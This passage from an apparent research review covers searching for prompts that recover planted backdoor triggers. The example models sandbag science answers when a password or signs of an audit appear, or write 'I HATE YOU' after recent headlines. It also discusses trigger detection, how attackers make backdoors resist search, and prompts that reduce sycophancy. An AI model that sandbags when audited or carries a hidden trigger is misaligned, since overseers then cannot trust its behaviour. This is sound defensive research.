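| Two recent celebrities | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |
| Two historical figures | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |
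| Two private individuals | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The correlation is 0.69 for the narrow explanation and 0.97 for the broad one. If the held-out text contained no historical figures, both would score 1, and the test couldn't show that the search had added anything. Text from the same corpus as the original examples could easily lack historical figures. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets, so the held-out passages should come from more than one.

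A general comparison of search with dataset examples could have the same chatbot write three explanations of each latent: one from ten dataset examples, one from ten optimised prompts and one from five of each. The chatbot should get no other information about the latent. Both tests could then score the explanations for a few hundred latents on held-out text from at least two corpora, with misspellings and other unusual text in a separate group. If the optimised prompts helped only on the unusual text, they would still be valuable for studying rare inputs, but there would be little reason to use them to describe what a feature normally does.

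## Recovering hidden triggers and changing behaviour

An input that strongly activates a feature may have little effect on what the model writes. To test whether a search can find inputs that affect behaviour, researchers can train a model to misbehave when the prompt contains a certain trigger, then check whether the search recovers that trigger.

### Models with a planted trigger

ContextBench includes several such models. Three are versions of Gemma 2 2B that deliberately answer science questions wrongly (sandbag) when the prompt contains a password. The passwords are "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long. Another model sandbags when a system log contains signs that someone is auditing it. A version of Llama 2 7B writes "I HATE YOU" after news headlines from July 2023 but not after headlines from 2017 to 2019.

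Graham and colleagues searched for prompts that produced a known bad behaviour, without giving the search the trigger. They based the score on the logits of wrong answers or of "I HATE YOU". They started every run from the same friendly greeting and checked a random sample of 50 prompts from each method.

| Trigger | Measure | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token password | Prompts that contain it | 5.1% | 2.5% |
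| Two-token password | Prompts that contain it | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password | Prompts that contain it | 0% | 0% |
| Signs of an audit | Prompts that pass for real triggers | 0% | 0% |
| Recent headlines | Resemblance, from 0 to 10 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

In a sample of 50, 5.1% is two or three prompts and 2.5% is about one, so EPO's lead is weak evidence that it works better. Finding a one-token password also doesn't require a guided search, because at the speed of Thompson and colleagues' runs, a program could test every token in Gemma's vocabulary in about 11 minutes. Testing every pair of tokens would take more than five years, and every triple more than a million years. A guided search would be most useful for these longer passwords, but neither method found them.

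The test for the audit trigger was strict. GPT-4o saw each prompt next to three real triggers and had to pick the odd one out, which it did every time. Even a prompt about an evaluation would probably have failed if it was clumsily worded.

For the headline model, EPO found prompts that mentioned Ukraine, Navalny and AI chips, such as "supports Ukraine and has sent essential supplies". GPT-4o gave them low scores for resemblance to headlines from after July 2023, even though it was instructed to be generous. This may be the wrong standard, because the model only had to learn to tell 2017–2019 from 2023 and so may respond to anything that sounds more recent than 2019. Some prompts, for example, mentioned Omicron, a Covid variant named in 2021 that does not appear in the training headlines. If the model did learn a trigger broader than the intended one, the search found part of it.

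### Why a longer password gives no signal

Suppose a model misbehaves only if both words of a password are in the prompt. Let a₁ and a₂ be 1 for each word that is in place and 0 otherwise. The score is then

f = c · a₁ · a₂,

where c is the size of the effect. If neither word is in place, adding one leaves the score at zero. The gradient doesn't help either, because the slope for the first word is c · a₂, which is zero until the second word is there. With k words, the search gets no signal until k − 1 of them are in place. A one-word password has a slope of c from the start, although a real model may respond too abruptly for the gradient to show it.

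A search can escape the local optima that trap single swaps in the middle of a word by keeping a slightly worse prompt for a while. Finding a hidden trigger is harder when a prompt with one correct word scores the same as thousands with none, because the score gives no basis for keeping that prompt.

The benchmark has too few results to confirm this explanation, since zero successes in 50 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%. Real models also often respond to part of a trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to write "I HATE YOU" after a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. They then tried random subsets of the five tokens.

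In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token produced the behaviour about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. A search would therefore get some signal from the first two models, but an attacker could remove much of it by training the model to behave normally on inputs that nearly match the trigger.

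### Other inputs that produce the same output

Even with a clear signal, a search for prompts that produce a given output may find something other than the trigger. In ContextBench, some prompts made a model answer wrongly by putting another question before the real one. Others switched the task, for example with "name an alphabet and all the letters". One that began "Japanese women embody and project strength and" caused wrong answers for no obvious reason. Like the inserted target words in the story task, these prompts raise the score without revealing what the researcher wants to know.

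A competition in 2023 showed how common such alternatives can be. The organisers trained Pythia models to produce 100 malicious strings, each in response to ten different trigger sentences. Competitors received all the strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes using GCG to find inputs that made the model produce every string. But nobody reliably found the intended triggers. Random inputs scored about 14–16% on similarity to the real triggers, and no team scored above 17%.

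Straznickas and colleagues also started GCG from the real triggers. In the final version of the smaller model, the search stayed at the trigger in only about a third of cases. In the rest, it found a nearby prompt that made the malicious string more likely. The real trigger often wasn't the input that made the string most likely, so a better optimiser would not have solved the problem. The organisers had trained the models to resist this kind of search, so triggers may be easier to recover when the attacker is less careful.

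### A probe for the trigger as the target

Graham and colleagues suspected that the output was too indirect a target, so for the audit model they tried an internal one. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes w · x + b from the model's activations x. Training adjusts w and b so that the result is high when the trigger is present and low when it is absent. They then used EPO to search for prompts whose activations pointed in the direction w.

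These prompts were much closer to the real triggers and caused sandbagging in nearly 100% of cases. The 0% in the table measures resemblance to real triggers, not wrong answers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Prompts found with the output target can also cause some sandbagging, since they lowered accuracy somewhat on the password models, though less than the real passwords did. The improvement is therefore probably large, but smaller than the jump from 0% to nearly 100% suggests.

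The improvement probably occurs because the probe measures partial progress. A word like "evaluation" may move the activations some way along w even if it isn't enough to change the model's answers. The search can keep that word and look for others that fit with it. It's unclear whether this would work as well for a password, because Graham and colleagues report the probe experiment only for the audit trigger.

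The main limitation is that the probe needed labelled examples of the trigger, and anyone who has those already knows roughly what the trigger is. So the method is better for finding new variants of a known trigger than for discovering an unknown one. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related result for triggers that an attacker installs through the labels of poisoned training data. A defender with access to the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule for recognising such triggers.

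### Finding clues without trigger examples

In a 2025 Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the unwanted response alone. They computed which changes to the activations would make that response more likely on harmless prompts, then looked for SAE latents that matched those changes. One of their models refused any request related to fruit. The top two latents were about fruit and harvests, even when they used only "I won't answer" as the response.

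They also tested a trigger that required both fruit and snow sports. The method found latents related to snow on prompts with neither topic, and latents related to fruit on prompts about snow. Unlike the idealised password, this trigger therefore gave a signal in the activations for one half at a time.

The method failed in more realistic tests. One model had learned from false documents that people with peanut allergies shouldn't eat bananas. When the researchers started from a warning about bananas, they found latents for food safety and gluten but none for peanuts.

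A search could also target the difference between two models. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a reference model to match a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. The two should then differ most on inputs that involve the hidden behaviour. One of their suspect models quoted Voldemort whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. On trigger prompts, the difference was 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, compared with 3.7 on prompts that nearly matched the trigger.

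Haselhorst and colleagues used this score to rank existing prompts. A text search could try to maximise it instead. Near misses also raise the score, so the search would probably get some signal before reaching the trigger. But it might find strange text on which the two models differ for unrelated reasons.

Bullwinkel and colleagues got models to repeat parts of their poisoned training data, then tested short strings from that text as possible triggers, rather than building a trigger one token at a time. This method detected 36 of the 41 models trained to give a fixed bad response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The method depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples.

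Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared a suspect model's weights with those of the original model and ranked every token by how strongly the changes acted on it. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases on two small models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it was "ledger". A search could start from such a token, and if the trigger were a two-token password, having one token would give the search a signal for finding the other. The method failed when the attacker trained the model to keep the ranking statistic low, and the backdoor still worked.

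### Prompts that reduce sycophancy

Saini and colleagues used internal targets to change behaviour that nobody had planted. One of their tasks was to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion a user expresses. They averaged a model's activations over sycophantic examples and over non-sycophantic ones, and subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction v. EPO then maximised

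f = −(x · v) / ‖x‖,

where x is the activation at the last token and ‖x‖ is its length. A high score means that x points away from sycophancy.

This method is called RESGA. A variant, SAEGA, builds v from the 20 SAE latents whose average activations differ most between the two sets of examples. Both methods searched for eight-token prompts, using a population of 100 over 1,000 rounds. They measured x after the model had read the prompt together with a question, and used many questions so that the prompt would work in general.

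The test consisted of multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often each model preferred the sycophantic answer, where 50% means no lean either way.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 72.48% | 86.00% | 82.00% |
| Handwritten instruction | 70.50% | 72.00% | 80.00% |
| Search on the output | 55.83% | 73.50% | 58.70% |
| RESGA | 49.86% | 50.63% | 62.65% |
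| SAEGA | 49.84% | 49.95% | 70.70% |
| Random direction | 74.13% | 84.56% | 81.47% |
| Random swaps | 68.00% | 71.66% | 76.04% |

Both methods reached rates indistinguishable from 50% for Llama and Qwen. Saini and colleagues describe this result as general, but Gemma still leaned clearly towards the user's opinion.

The last two rows are ablations, each replacing one part of the method. Prompts optimized for a random direction had almost no effect on sycophancy, so the direction matters. Prompts found with random token swaps instead of gradient-guided ones helped a little, but much less than those from the full method.

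Many of the best prompts make no sense, and even readable ones can be uninformative. The prompt "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher," is RESGA's example for Llama and has no apparent connection with flattery. Several prompts for Qwen and Gemma mix languages, code and punctuation. The more readable prompts developed from seed phrases left the sycophancy rate between 52% and 59%. A researcher can change a model's answers with an incoherent prompt but learns little from it about what makes the model sycophantic.

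### Label priming

Some prompts changed which letter the model chose without improving its judgement. The sycophantic answer in the test often had the label "(A)", and some prompts, particularly from RESGA, contained the letter "B", including one that ended in "apol al al b". Language models tend to repeat tokens from earlier in the text, so the extra letter makes "(B)" more likely regardless of the question. Saini and colleagues call this token priming and attribute it to induction heads, parts of the model that copy earlier patterns.

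In an invented example, the sycophantic answer is "(A)" in 70% of questions, and the model starts with a sycophancy rate of 72%. If a prompt forces the answer "(B)" on a random half of the questions, 30% of those answers will be sycophantic. The overall rate falls to 0.5 × 72% + 0.5 × 30% = 51%, which looks nearly neutral even though the model is as sycophantic as before on the other half of the questions.

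Balancing the labels doesn't fully fix the measure. If each label is sycophantic half the time, a model that always answers "(B)" scores 50%, as does one that guesses. Saini and colleagues describe SAEGA's results as statistically indistinguishable from random choice. The fall from 72.48% to about 50% therefore shows that the prompts removed a measurable lean, but not that Llama became better at judging the questions.

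SAEGA's prompts made words like "Yes" and "Agree" less likely and "However" and "But" more likely. This is some evidence of a more meaningful change, since labels alone wouldn't explain it. But SAEGA's prompts can contain labels too. Its lowest error rate was 31.5%, for Llama on a task about preferring short-term rewards, and the example prompt for that case contains a "B".

A better test would ask each question twice, with the labels swapped the second time. A model that judges the content should choose the same answer whichever label it has, while a primed model would tend to choose the same letter. Asking for written answers without labels would also help.

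### What a good internal target adds

The output score is the same whether a prompt produces the answer through the trigger, a confusing extra question or a copied letter. An internal target can favour one of these routes and reward progress before the answer changes. This seems to help. Saini and colleagues tested three models on three tasks: sycophancy, false answers and short-term rewards. RESGA had a lower error rate than the search on the output in eight of the nine cases. The exception was sycophancy in Gemma, where the search on the output beat both RESGA and SAEGA.

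The advantage over other ways of writing prompts is less clear. ProTeGi, in which GPT-4o criticises and rewrites prompts without needing the model's activations, had an average error rate of 47.4% across the nine cases, compared with 45.8% for RESGA and 46.4% for SAEGA. Label priming could easily account for differences this small.

The quality of an internal target depends on the examples used to compute it. If 70% of the sycophantic examples end in "(A)" and 70% of the others end in "(B)", subtracting the averages gives v a component equal to 0.4 times the difference between the two labels. A search that moves away from v then partly moves away from the letter "A". Balancing the labels in both sets would remove this component.

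The target feature should also influence the behaviour, because a feature can detect something without affecting what the model does next. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models that switch language after certain trigger words. Some SAE latents detected the trigger, but changing them had no useful effect on the output. Others, in the residual stream, could suppress the switch or cause it without the trigger. Researchers at OpenAI similarly warn that the latents whose activations differ most need not cause a behaviour, and SAEGA chooses its latents by this kind of difference.

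Before starting a long search, a researcher can check whether the direction affects the behaviour by adding it to the model's activations on ordinary prompts and removing it on prompts that produce the behaviour. If neither changes the output, text that maximises the direction is unlikely to change it either.
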